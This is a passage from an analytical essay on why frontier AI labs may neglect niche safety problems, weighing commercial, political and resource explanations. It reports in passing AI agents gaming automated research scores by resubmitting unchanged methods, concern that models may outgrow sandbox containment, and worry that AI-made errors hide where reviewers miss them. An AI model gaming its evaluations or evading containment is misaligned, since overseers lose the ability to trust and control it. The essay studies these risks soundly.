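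Delaney and colleagues did not assess AI welfare, but work on it probably brings labs little commercial return. Taking the subject seriously might help a lab recruit some people but make it look foolish to others. A finding that models have interests could lead to limits on how companies train or sell them. The AI systems that might benefit are not customers, so a lab would gain almost nothing from helping them unless its users or staff cared about it.

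A commercial return can also affect how well a lab does the work. Delaney and colleagues noted that labs may want to develop their own safety tests to influence what regulators require, and that they have an incentive to make those tests too easy. A large testing budget is therefore weaker evidence of a lab's concern about a risk than it appears.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, blame commercial incentives for gaps in what companies publish. They found that only 4% of the safety and reliability papers from five AI companies covered a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, medical and financial uses, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They argue that companies may avoid research that could hurt sales or invite regulation. A comparison with six American universities gives this explanation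 only modest support. The universities' figure was only 6%, though they don't sell chatbots. Their lack of data on how people use commercial models may explain some of that low figure. Labs also have good reason to work on hallucinations, which annoy customers, and may simply not publish the results.

Safety work may earn a lab more through its reputation than appears in its quarterly results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, and that this might encourage more investment in safety than short-term competition would. It also says that there is little empirical evidence on underinvestment. A lab that expects to be in business for decades should take more of the future harm into account, provided people could trace the harm back to it.

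### Founders' and employees' values

One objection to this view is that people also work on safety for reasons other than money. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, called the purely profit-driven company an abstraction that they did not find plausible. They used it as a "worst case scenario" because other motives usually favour safety. They also warned that treating companies as driven by profit can make them more profit-driven. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

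Delaney and colleagues nonetheless left labs' values out of their analysis. They argued that it is unclear how a general wish to reduce risk would affect the choice between research areas, and that labs may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

The first part of that reply is too hasty, because even a modest concern for other people, applied evenly, would raise spending by the largest proportion on the problems that pay least. If the invented lab valued each dollar of harm prevented at an extra 10 cents, regardless of who would have suffered it, its effective share would rise from 50% to 60% on the first problem and from 2% to 12% on the second. Its spending would rise by a fifth on the first, from $50 million to $60 million, and sixfold on the second, from $2 million to $12 million.

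Founders and researchers often care more about some dangers or methods than others. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's interest in interpretability may owe more to the company's values and history than to general corporate incentives. The same may be true of its work on model organisms. Such values can lead a lab to fund work on an unprofitable problem, but only if somebody there already cares about it.

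### How to tell this view from the size view

Christensen's theory and the commercial one agree about many problems, so only some cases can separate them:

| Problem | If size decides | If commercial return decides |
|---|---|---|
| Needs few people, affects products | Neglected | Funded |
| Needs few people, does not affect products | Neglected | Neglected |
| Needs many people, affects products | Funded | Funded |
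| Needs many people, does not affect products | Funded | Neglected |

A list of neglected niche problems with no commercial value would therefore support both views equally. Better evidence would come from small teams that fix product faults, or from problems that could occupy a hundred researchers but would earn the lab no money.

The views also differ on what happens as a lab grows. The size view predicts that the lab will lose interest in small problems. In Tsoy's model, one round of safety training improves the AI system for every firm that uses it, so the lab's return rises with the number of firms it serves. A growing lab should then spend more on faults that its customers notice, even if fixing them takes only a few people.

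Another test of this view is whether labs change safety staffing in response to events that change the share of the benefit they capture, such as a new liability law or a product that exposes customers to the risk. If commercial return decides staffing, both small and large labs should add people to multi-agent safety when they start selling agents that deal with one another.

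## The view that budgets follow internal power

People at a large lab want more staff and compute than the lab has, and they want them for different things. Researchers training the next model want processors, product managers want engineers before a launch, and safety teams want some of both. According to the third view, how the lab divides its resources depends on who bargains best. Allocation is then political, even if nobody behaves badly. A director who sincerely believes in her own programme will argue for it and trade favours with colleagues, and she may end up with more than an equally deserving team that has nobody in the meeting.

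The benefits of safety work are hard to measure, which leaves much room for bargaining over its budget. When two directors disagree about those benefits and both have plausible arguments, the more influential one may prevail.

### The University of Illinois budget

The best-known test of this idea is Pfeffer and Salancik's *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process* (1974), which studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois, from physics to dairy science, over 13 years. It looked at each department's share of the general funds, which administrators could allocate with more discretion than other money.

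Pfeffer and Salancik measured power in two ways. They asked each department head to rate the power of every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale, with power defined as the ability to move decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also counted each department's seats on the main university committees. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

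The test amounts to estimating an equation of this kind:

budget share = *a* + *b* × need + *c* × power

If administrators considered only need, *c* would be zero. Pfeffer and Salancik controlled for each department's workload, national rank and faculty size, and found that more powerful departments still received a larger share of the budget. Teaching workload also mattered, so budgets reflected both need and power. They also found that the budgets of powerful departments followed workload and student demand less closely over the years, so a fall in student numbers was less of a threat to those departments.

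Pfeffer and Moore (1980) repeated the study on two University of California campuses. With enrolment and other measures held constant, each extra percentage point of committee seats was associated with about 0.2 points more of the budget. If there are 20 departments, the average one has 5% of the seats and 5% of the budget. Doubling its share of seats to 10% would raise its predicted share of the budget to roughly 6%, or about a fifth more money. The effect was stronger on the campus where money was tighter.

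Chaffee (1981) ran similar tests on 38 Stanford departments and found that power had a weaker effect than at Illinois. Stanford's provost judged requests against explicit criteria, which may have left less room for bargaining. A lab that published its criteria internally and kept to them might likewise reduce the advantage of well-connected teams.

### How a unit becomes powerful

In a companion paper, also from 1974, Salancik and Pfeffer asked why some Illinois departments had more power than others. Outside money was the best explanation. The share of a department's faculty paid from research grants and other restricted funds had a correlation of 0.76 with its power rating, compared with 0.14 for the amount of undergraduate teaching. Grants paid for graduate students and contributed to the university's overheads, and a department that failed to win them could not easily make up the loss.

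They concluded that a unit gains power by supplying something the organisation needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Hickson describes a similar theory in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, in which a powerful unit meets three conditions. It copes with an uncertainty that worries the rest of the organisation, it is hard to replace, and other units depend on its work.

A team that runs the safety tests a lab requires before a release meets all these conditions. Nobody knows in advance what the tests will find, few people can run them, and the launch has to wait for the results. Researchers who build model organisms may be just as hard to replace, but no launch waits for their work. They could quickly gain power if a deployed model started deceiving customers and only they understood why.

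Using this theory to explain the neglect of niche problems is somewhat circular. A problem counts as niche partly because few colleagues have a stake in it, and a team that nobody depends on has little power almost by definition. Showing that niche teams are weak therefore doesn't show that weakness causes the neglect. That would take evidence that, among equally small teams working on equally important problems, those with a powerful supporter fare differently from those without one.

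### Coalitions, attention and slack

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March (1963) explained how people with conflicting aims can run a company together without settling their differences. They described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and others. Each member stays as long as the terms, such as pay, dividends or a promise about policy, are good enough. The firm's goals result from these bargains and need not be consistent with one another.

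Managers can tolerate the inconsistency because they attend to goals one at a time. In Cyert and March's example, a company under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers does one and then the other. A lab might spend the spring on a launch and the autumn on security after a break-in, without deciding how much of one it would give up for the other. A lab that works this way attends to problems once they cause incidents, but it could neglect a danger that has not yet caused one for years, even if everybody there agrees that it matters.

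The coalition also holds together because a successful firm has slack, which Cyert and March defined as the difference between the firm's total resources and the payments needed to keep the coalition together. In good years, managers spend some of it on projects that a department badly wants but that a tight budget would never cover. The flexible pools of compute that Mark Chen described at OpenAI may work this way. When money is short, managers look for savings, and Cyert and March expected them to look in the parts of the firm least able to resist.

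Suppose 380 of the invented lab's 400 safety staff work on what leadership regards as commitments. The other 20 form four teams of five, each studying a niche problem that interested a particular manager. The lab then cuts safety staff by 5%. If it spread the cut evenly, each small team would lose a quarter of one person's time. If it protected its commitments, all four teams would disappear. Someone who saw only the total could not tell which had happened.

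In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Hills and Mahoney (1978) tested whether scarcity changed how administrators at the University of Minnesota divided discretionary budget increases among 30 units. They compared the lean years from 1971 to 1974 with better years before and after. In the better years, the increases went mainly to units that already had large budgets or heavy workloads. In the lean years, workload had no clear effect, and units with an advisory board of outsiders did best. Hills and Mahoney concluded that coalition behaviour is easiest to see when resources are scarce.

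Their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Seats on internal committees did not help a unit in lean years and were associated with smaller increases in good years. Units with large budgets also did worse than others in lean years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big units protect themselves at the expense of small ones. In both periods the equations accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The finding about advisory boards may still be relevant to niche safety teams, since outside funders or academic partners might give a small team leverage it could never build inside the lab.

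### The cost of lobbying

A team that can influence its own budget has a reason to spend time doing so. In *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) treat this as a cost of running an organisation. People spend time lobbying that they could have spent working, and executives make worse decisions when the lobbying succeeds. The organisation may also adopt rules to prevent lobbying, such as refusing to hear requests between budget rounds, but those rules can keep out useful information too.

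Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that the problem gets worse when one unit of a larger organisation is in decline. Its members may lose their jobs, and might save those jobs by persuading headquarters to take resources from another unit. This extra lobbying would not occur without the threat of layoffs, and there would be less of it, or none, in a company with a single line of business. Meyer and her co-authors use this argument to explain why companies often sell units that perform badly.

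Lobbying takes a larger share of a small team's time. Suppose that defending a team at a quarterly review takes 60 person-days of slides, meetings and extra experiments to impress an executive. A team of 80 has about 5,200 working days in a quarter and loses about 1% of them, while a team of eight has 520 and loses more than 11%. If every team lobbies equally hard, they all lose research time and may end up with the budgets they would have had anyway. Kahn reported quarterly compute reviews at OpenAI, which would give teams regular occasions to lobby.

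An internal sponsor saves a small team much of this work, because a senior person already attends the meetings and knows what the other executives want. The sponsor's support may also persuade them more than the slides do. A 1996 working paper, *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*, examined how organisations grade jobs, which affects what they pay. How much a department's power helped it win favourable gradings depended on the power of the positions concerned. By analogy, the success of a budget request could depend on the rank of the person making it as well as the standing of the team.

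### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

The closest evidence from technology companies comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who work to make AI products fair, transparent and safe. The two most relevant studies predate 2025, and neither focuses on frontier labs.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Fourteen of them worked on their projects alone, and 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. In a few organisations, enthusiastic employees had persuaded the leadership to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes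 made resources easier to get. Several interviewees had left their employers by the time the researchers submitted the paper a year later.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at companies with at least 6,000 employees. Interviewees said that colleagues were generally friendly but that product managers controlled the resources. Ethics staff sometimes had to ask a product team to pay for a new dataset or a fairness test from its own budget. A former engineer said that at times no vice-president would support the team if that meant delaying a launch. A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product.

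Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on relationships with particular managers and engineers. These relationships took months to build, and a reorganisation could undo them in a day.

These accounts come mainly from one side. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, and only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Staff in almost any department would say they need more support. Neither study compares successful requests with failed ones, so it is unclear whether the rejected projects deserved the money.

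Much of this evidence also fits the commercial view. One of Ali's interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product, as one would if only commercial value counted. The reorganisations are harder to explain that way. The interviewees found that getting a new boss made their work harder, although it does not change how much that work is worth to customers.

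More recent research suggests that the shortage has continued. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 reported some improvement as companies created dedicated roles, but practitioners still described large gaps in staffing. Some senior people in responsible AI directed hiring towards products, so a leader with a responsible-AI title will not necessarily sponsor that work.

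The number 120 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the studies relied on interviews and so share the same weakness. Only two of the 161 involved controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues do report a pattern that helps to separate the views: start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies in supporting responsible-AI work, because they were struggling to survive and moving fast. The size view predicts the opposite, except at companies too small to spare a workable team. Slack explains the pattern more easily, since a start-up has little to spare for work that can wait.

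Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults. They attribute some of the problems they found, such as the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers, to organisational resistance and inertia. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience of the work, and some were university researchers or worked for outside firms. The study supports the general point that an organisation can hire people to find problems and then give them little influence, but it offers little evidence about how a frontier lab sets budgets.

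### Researchers who can threaten to leave

Technical staff at frontier labs may be in a stronger position than the people in these studies. *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because labs cannot easily replace them. An AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, many employees threatened to leave, and he returned.

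The investor's evidence is mostly well-known incidents and private conversations, and he concedes that leaders control the budgets for training models. In the OpenAI episode, staff used their power to restore a chief executive, not to fund work on a safety problem. In Hickson's terms, the researchers who build the main model are hard to replace and central to the company. A specialist in AI welfare may be just as hard to replace, but is less central because they could resign without delaying the company's other work.

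Niche problems could still benefit indirectly. If a researcher the lab badly wants to keep asks for five people to study multi-agent safety, an executive may agree just to keep that researcher happy. The researcher can then sponsor the work without managing anyone. This influence may not last. The forum post *ai safety has 12 months left* argues that productivity in AI is shifting from labour to capital, and that labs will eventually stop trying to please their researchers and focus on their shareholders. The 12-month deadline is speculative, but the mechanism follows from the theory of power, in which people lose influence once the organisation can get what they supply elsewhere.

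### Does power follow merit?

A defender of the labs could accept Pfeffer and Salancik's findings and still deny that anything had gone wrong. If units gain power by solving the organisation's most pressing problems, a budget that follows power also roughly follows merit. Salancik and Pfeffer make a similar argument in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, where they describe political power as one of the few mechanisms that keep an organisation in line with reality. They worry more about settled authority, rules and management information systems, which can shield leaders from changes in the outside world.

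The argument works best for problems with visible effects. A department that wins grants visibly brings in money, and a team that fixes an embarrassing fault gets credit for it. A niche safety team could be right about an unseen danger for ten years and gain no influence until an accident happens. Power may therefore follow merit among teams that deal with current faults but not among those that prepare for rare or future ones.

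The Illinois study cannot show how far power and merit overlap. Physics students cost more to teach than classics students, and controls for workload, rank and faculty numbers would not capture that difference. If the expensive departments also had more committee seats, some of the apparent effect of power would be an effect of cost. The companion paper's correlation of 0.90 between a department's seats on the university research board and its share of graduate fellowships is similarly hard to interpret, because the board itself made some of the decisions. Using the department heads' ratings as the measure of power gave a correlation of 0.58, which fell to about 0.25 after controls.

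The opposite risk is mistaking power for merit. The Illinois department heads ranked the number of graduate students as the best basis for dividing the budget, and departments with large grants could attract more graduate students. The powerful departments may have helped to make that criterion seem natural. A lab that judged its safety teams by their influence on the flagship model would likewise be using a rule that looks neutral but favours the teams closest to the model. If power shapes the official criteria, controlling for them hides part of its effect.

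Politics is also too easy an explanation after the event. If a niche team grows, one can say that it must have had a friend in the leadership, and if it shrinks, that the friend must have lost influence. Budgets sometimes involve less politics than theorists expect. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, a field study of how managers set the budget for an electronic data processing department, reported less bargaining than the researchers had hypothesized. The study covered only one department, but its hypotheses were clear enough for the findings to contradict them.

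### What should happen when a sponsor leaves

If the power view is right, a niche team should do well while it has an internal sponsor and shrink after that sponsor leaves, unless someone of similar rank takes over. To test this fairly, an observer has to identify the sponsor before the budget round, based on who got the team's last budget approved. Otherwise, the observer could pick whichever executive fits the prediction.

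The size and commercial views predict no such change, because the problem still needs as many people and is still worth as much to customers. The danger has not shrunk either, so a lab that allocated staff by risk alone would have no reason to cut the team.

A comparison group is necessary because small teams may shrink for reasons other than losing a sponsor. Suppose ten small teams lose their sponsors and shrink from an average of eight people to five within a year, while ten similar teams keep their sponsors and shrink from eight to seven. The observer should then attribute two of the three departures per team to the missing sponsors, and the other to whatever affected all the teams.

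Two complications could make the effect look larger than it is. A sponsor may resign because the lab has already turned against the team, in which case the decline caused the departure. For this reason, Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in 2024, just before the company disbanded the Superalignment team he co-led, is hard to interpret on its own. Team members may also follow a sponsor they admire to another company. Headcount would then fall even if the lab had not changed the budget, so approved openings and compute are better measures.

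The best tests would be cases where a sponsor leaves for reasons unrelated to the team, such as illness or a family move. Those are rare, but reorganisations are common and can also separate a team from its sponsor without changing the problem it works on. If niche teams usually kept their openings and compute through two or three budget rounds under a new and indifferent boss, that would be strong evidence against the power view. It would also be strong evidence against it if sponsors usually appeared only after a team had produced good results, since the results would then explain both the sponsor and the budget.

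## The view that large labs resource these problems well enough

A niche team can lose its sponsor, shrink, and still have as many people as its problem needs. Defenders of the labs therefore want critics to show that more staff would have reduced risk. A low headcount, a commercial motive, or a lost budget fight does not show this. The defenders have five main arguments, each independent of the others.

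### A small problem needs a small team

If a lab has divided its staff so that one more person would reduce risk equally on any problem, its smallest problems will have tiny teams and some will have nobody. Labs also have more ideas than people, so even a well-run lab has to leave some good ones waiting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

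The main difficulty is that a lab may not know which problems are small. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing resources between research directions as a task that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper points out that most 19th-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could test the idea safely, but a lab that misjudges a danger might find out only after it has released the model.

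A problem's size can also change from one model to the next. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that some failures were so minor in weaker models that nobody built a test for them, but could become dangerous in more capable ones. A lab may be wrong to keep ignoring a failure that it was right to ignore two years ago, and without a test its managers would have no warning.

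Defenders can reply that an outside critic who thinks a problem deserves eight people is also guessing at its size, with less information than the lab has. That is fair, but the uncertainty is a reason to investigate, and a lab with hundreds of safety staff could easily spare one researcher to study a neglected problem for three months. Uncertainty about a problem's size makes a tiny team easy to defend, but having no team for years is harder to justify unless somebody has looked into the problem and found little there.

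### Safety work outside the safety teams

When outsiders count their safety staff, labs often reply that much of their safety work happens in other teams, which is plausible. Chen and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Since that training is a normal stage of building the model, a count of dedicated safety teams could miss some of the people who do it.

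Suppose 30 engineers at the invented lab each spend a tenth of their time on a niche problem. Together they work as many hours on it as three full-time researchers, but a count of dedicated teams would leave out their work.

The 30 engineers together put in three researchers' worth of hours, but they may produce less than three researchers would, because each has a launch date to meet and none has a free week to build an experiment. They are also most likely to work on faults that appear in their own product. An engineer working on a chatbot will hear from users if the chatbot flatters them, but may see no sign of trouble between AI agents from different companies until there is an accident.

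Embedding helps with problems that show up in products, because the person who finds a fault can often fix it. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to ask product managers for the time and money to do so. So embedded work probably covers some of the problems critics list, but not all. Outsiders can't easily tell which ones it covers, and a lab could claim almost any amount of embedded work. The claim is more convincing when the lab can name a fix or a test that resulted from the work.

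### What a few people can do inside a large lab

Researchers at a large lab can use models that outsiders cannot. Chen and colleagues, for example, had an AI agent improve an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on a test of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

Access can also show that an idea does not work. Wen and colleagues tried one of their methods on Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. An outside group could have published the method without finding this out.

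But most of Chen and colleagues' experiments used small models that anyone can download, and each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single processor. They have published their code, so a university group could do similar work. A lab's advantage therefore ranges from large to slight, depending on the problem.

Even a large advantage doesn't justify a small team. Suppose access and compute make each researcher *k* times as productive. With logarithmic returns, *n* researchers then reduce expected harm in proportion to

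*w* × ln(*k* × *n*) = *w* × ln *k* + *w* × ln *n*

The first term on the right is a bonus that stays the same whether the team has eight people or 80. One more person is still worth about *w*/*n*, so the lab should assign as many people as it would without the advantage.

Defenders could answer that a niche problem offers a limited amount of useful work, whereas the logarithmic curve keeps rising. If four well-equipped people can do everything useful, a fifth adds nothing. Good tools may also let a team of three do work that would otherwise need the minimum of five. Both replies assume that the team gets the tools, but the lab controls its spare resources, and executives can refuse to share them, as they could at OpenAI.

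### Whether headquarters picks the best projects

A large organisation can also move resources from a poor project to a better one. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, modelled this advantage in internal capital markets, where a company's headquarters divides money among its divisions. A bank can refuse to lend to a weak business, but only headquarters can take that business's money and give it to a stronger one, because it controls both. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote Stein's description of headquarters' task as "to pick winners and losers".

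A company might have two divisions that each earn $10 million and cannot borrow. Each has a project that could use up to $20 million. One project returns $1.40 for every dollar invested, and the other returns $1.05. As separate companies, they would each invest their own $10 million and get back $24.5 million in total. Headquarters can instead put all $20 million into the better project and get back $28 million, a gain of $3.5 million without raising any outside money.

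The head of research at a lab can move staff and compute from one problem to another. A charity that funds safety research can turn down a university's application, but it can't move the university's researchers to a more dangerous problem. If the lab's leaders judge projects well, their giving a niche problem few resources is some evidence that it didn't deserve more.

Stein's model gives less support to this view when a lab has many dissimilar safety problems, because it implies that headquarters may sometimes do better with a small, focused set of projects. A director comparing two ways to stop jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request) may overrate both by the same amount and still rank them correctly. If the director compares work on jailbreaks with work on AI welfare, the errors are less likely to match, so the ranking is less reliable.

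Stein himself helped develop the best-known objection. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) modelled division managers who lobby for resources. Headquarters has to compensate them to make them stop, and because it also answers to outside investors, it may do so with larger budgets instead of cash. Stronger divisions then tend to subsidise weaker ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of "socialism".

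A weak division in the model is one with poor investment opportunities, whatever its size, so the model does not predict that small teams will be under-resourced. A niche team with a promising problem would be a strong division and could lose staff to a large programme that had run out of good ideas, while one with a poor problem and a persuasive leader might get too many resources. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that a lab's budget reflects merit, but it does not show which teams gain.

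Some evidence from business supports the objection. Brusco and Panunzi describe a wide consensus that investors value diversified companies below comparable focused ones, but they say the reason is much less clear. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein's follow-up, found the distortion more pronounced in conglomerates whose managers owned few shares. By 1994, 55 of the 165 companies had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and they tended to sell the smaller ones. Their investment then looked more like that of independent companies in the same industries.

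Defenders can fairly say that a lab's safety teams have more in common than a conglomerate's divisions do. Their leaders often understand one another's work, which makes exaggeration riskier. However, giving executives more shares, the remedy that Scharfstein's finding suggests, would not help much with safety. It would make them care more about the company's value, which a lab can raise without reducing risks to other people.

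### Robinson's claim about resources

Several of these arguments assume that more staff or money would help. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, doubts that they would help with alignment. He had led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, Robinson called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering problem, and he thinks nobody knows how to do it. "It's not that we haven't got the resources," he said, and he did not blame a lack of effort either.

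Robinson explained the difficulty in a WBOI radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Developers can keep a model in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it, but they are also training models that are good at breaking out of sandboxes. If a model becomes better at escaping than people are at containing it, they will have to rely on the model's disposition to behave well when nobody is watching. Robinson thinks labs need new science to make sure models have that disposition.

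If he is right, doubling a small team's budget might achieve very little. But he is better placed to describe how the company prepared its launches than to judge what alignment researchers could do with more help. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer, and that his job was to explain OpenAI's models to people outside the technical teams.

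People usually fund research on a problem because they don't yet know how to solve it. Wen and colleagues, who do this research, say a shortage of researchers is holding back progress. Both they and Robinson could be right if there is plenty of money but too few people with the right skills. A lab that can't find specialists to hire can train them, but this takes several years. Robinson was also talking about alignment as a whole, on which labs already employ many people. Progress on a problem with only two researchers could be slow because so few people work on it.

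Robinson's essay about his resignation, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, is evidence against this view. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience in making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his judgement that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wants labs to have the layers of redundancy found in airports and nuclear plants. In aviation, for example, other checks should prevent a crash if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box.

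A large lab could hire a dozen people with this experience for a tiny part of its payroll. If Robinson is right about the danger, the lack of such hires looks like a neglected niche problem, since no product team is waiting for them. Their work is also easy to undervalue, because a second check usually finds nothing that the first one missed, and in an ordinary quarter the person doing it may seem to contribute nothing.

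Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Mint reports that the company replied that it is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Those measures may reduce risk, but they don't explain why Robinson met nobody from aviation or nuclear safety. Mowshowitz says that to his knowledge Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either, though this is weak evidence because he has no list of their staff.

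### Whether AI labour makes small projects cheap

If AI agents could do much of the research, a lab could take on a small problem without moving many people off a large one. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced a study in which Wen and colleagues tested agents on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in total.

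In August, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. Their report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result more accurately.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 began with a survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

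share of gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

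For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see how an idea performed and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and was probably partly due to luck. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

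The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, plus the cost of processors for training. The same work would cost about $5,300 at the hourly rate of $22, including compute, that Wen and colleagues paid for their agents. A manager could probably fund that without a senior sponsor.

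If AI agents cost almost nothing and let one person at the invented lab do what once took a team of five, the lab could justify staffing much smaller problems. The threshold below which it should assign nobody to a problem would fall from about 0.8% of weighted risk to about 0.16%.

That estimate leaves out the work of checking the agents, which could take up most of a small team's time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the earlier study, agents cheated in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes in AI-generated research to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because training rewards work that looks right to people. They worry most about tasks with no clear measure of success, and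 many niche problems have none.

### Who chooses the problems

Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in a released model. Few niche problems would meet the first condition. Their list of ten failures includes deception and power seeking, which other researchers study with model organisms. The list omits AI welfare and the risks of many agents interacting.

The agents also depended on work that people had already done. People had chosen or built the benchmarks for every failure in the main experiments, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without them the agents would have nothing to improve against. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods relied on a single known technique. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran that test only once. Agents would have less to build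 on in a field with few papers.

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A lab would then have to pay somebody to build a test for a niche problem before it could use cheap agents to work on it. Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of this step with a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. That could help with harmful behaviour that people recognise on sight, but it would be little use for AI welfare, where people do not yet agree on what would count as harm.

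Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the targets in the early stages of automation. Later, agents may propose research directions and ways to measure progress, while people divide the resources much as a funding body does. Managers would still decide which problems to fund, so commercial pressure and internal influence could affect the choice. In the August study, agents did about as well choosing their own approach as starting from a researcher's idea, but people had already chosen which failure to fix.

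Wen and colleagues say that handing well-specified problems to agents should free researchers for vaguer and riskier work that needs human judgement. Staffing decisions over the next few years will test this. If few people work on niche problems because labour is short, those problems should gain researchers as agents take over the work on sycophancy and jailbreaks. A shortage of labour was probably not the main obstacle if labs instead assign both the agents and the freed researchers to the same well-studied failures.

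## How much of a lab's staff and compute goes to safety

Labs publish very little about how many people and how much compute they devote to safety, though these figures are needed to tell whether labs move researchers to neglected problems. The best public evidence is an outside estimate of staff numbers at four companies and Anthropic's own estimate of its compute for a single week.

### Glass.ai's count of safety staff

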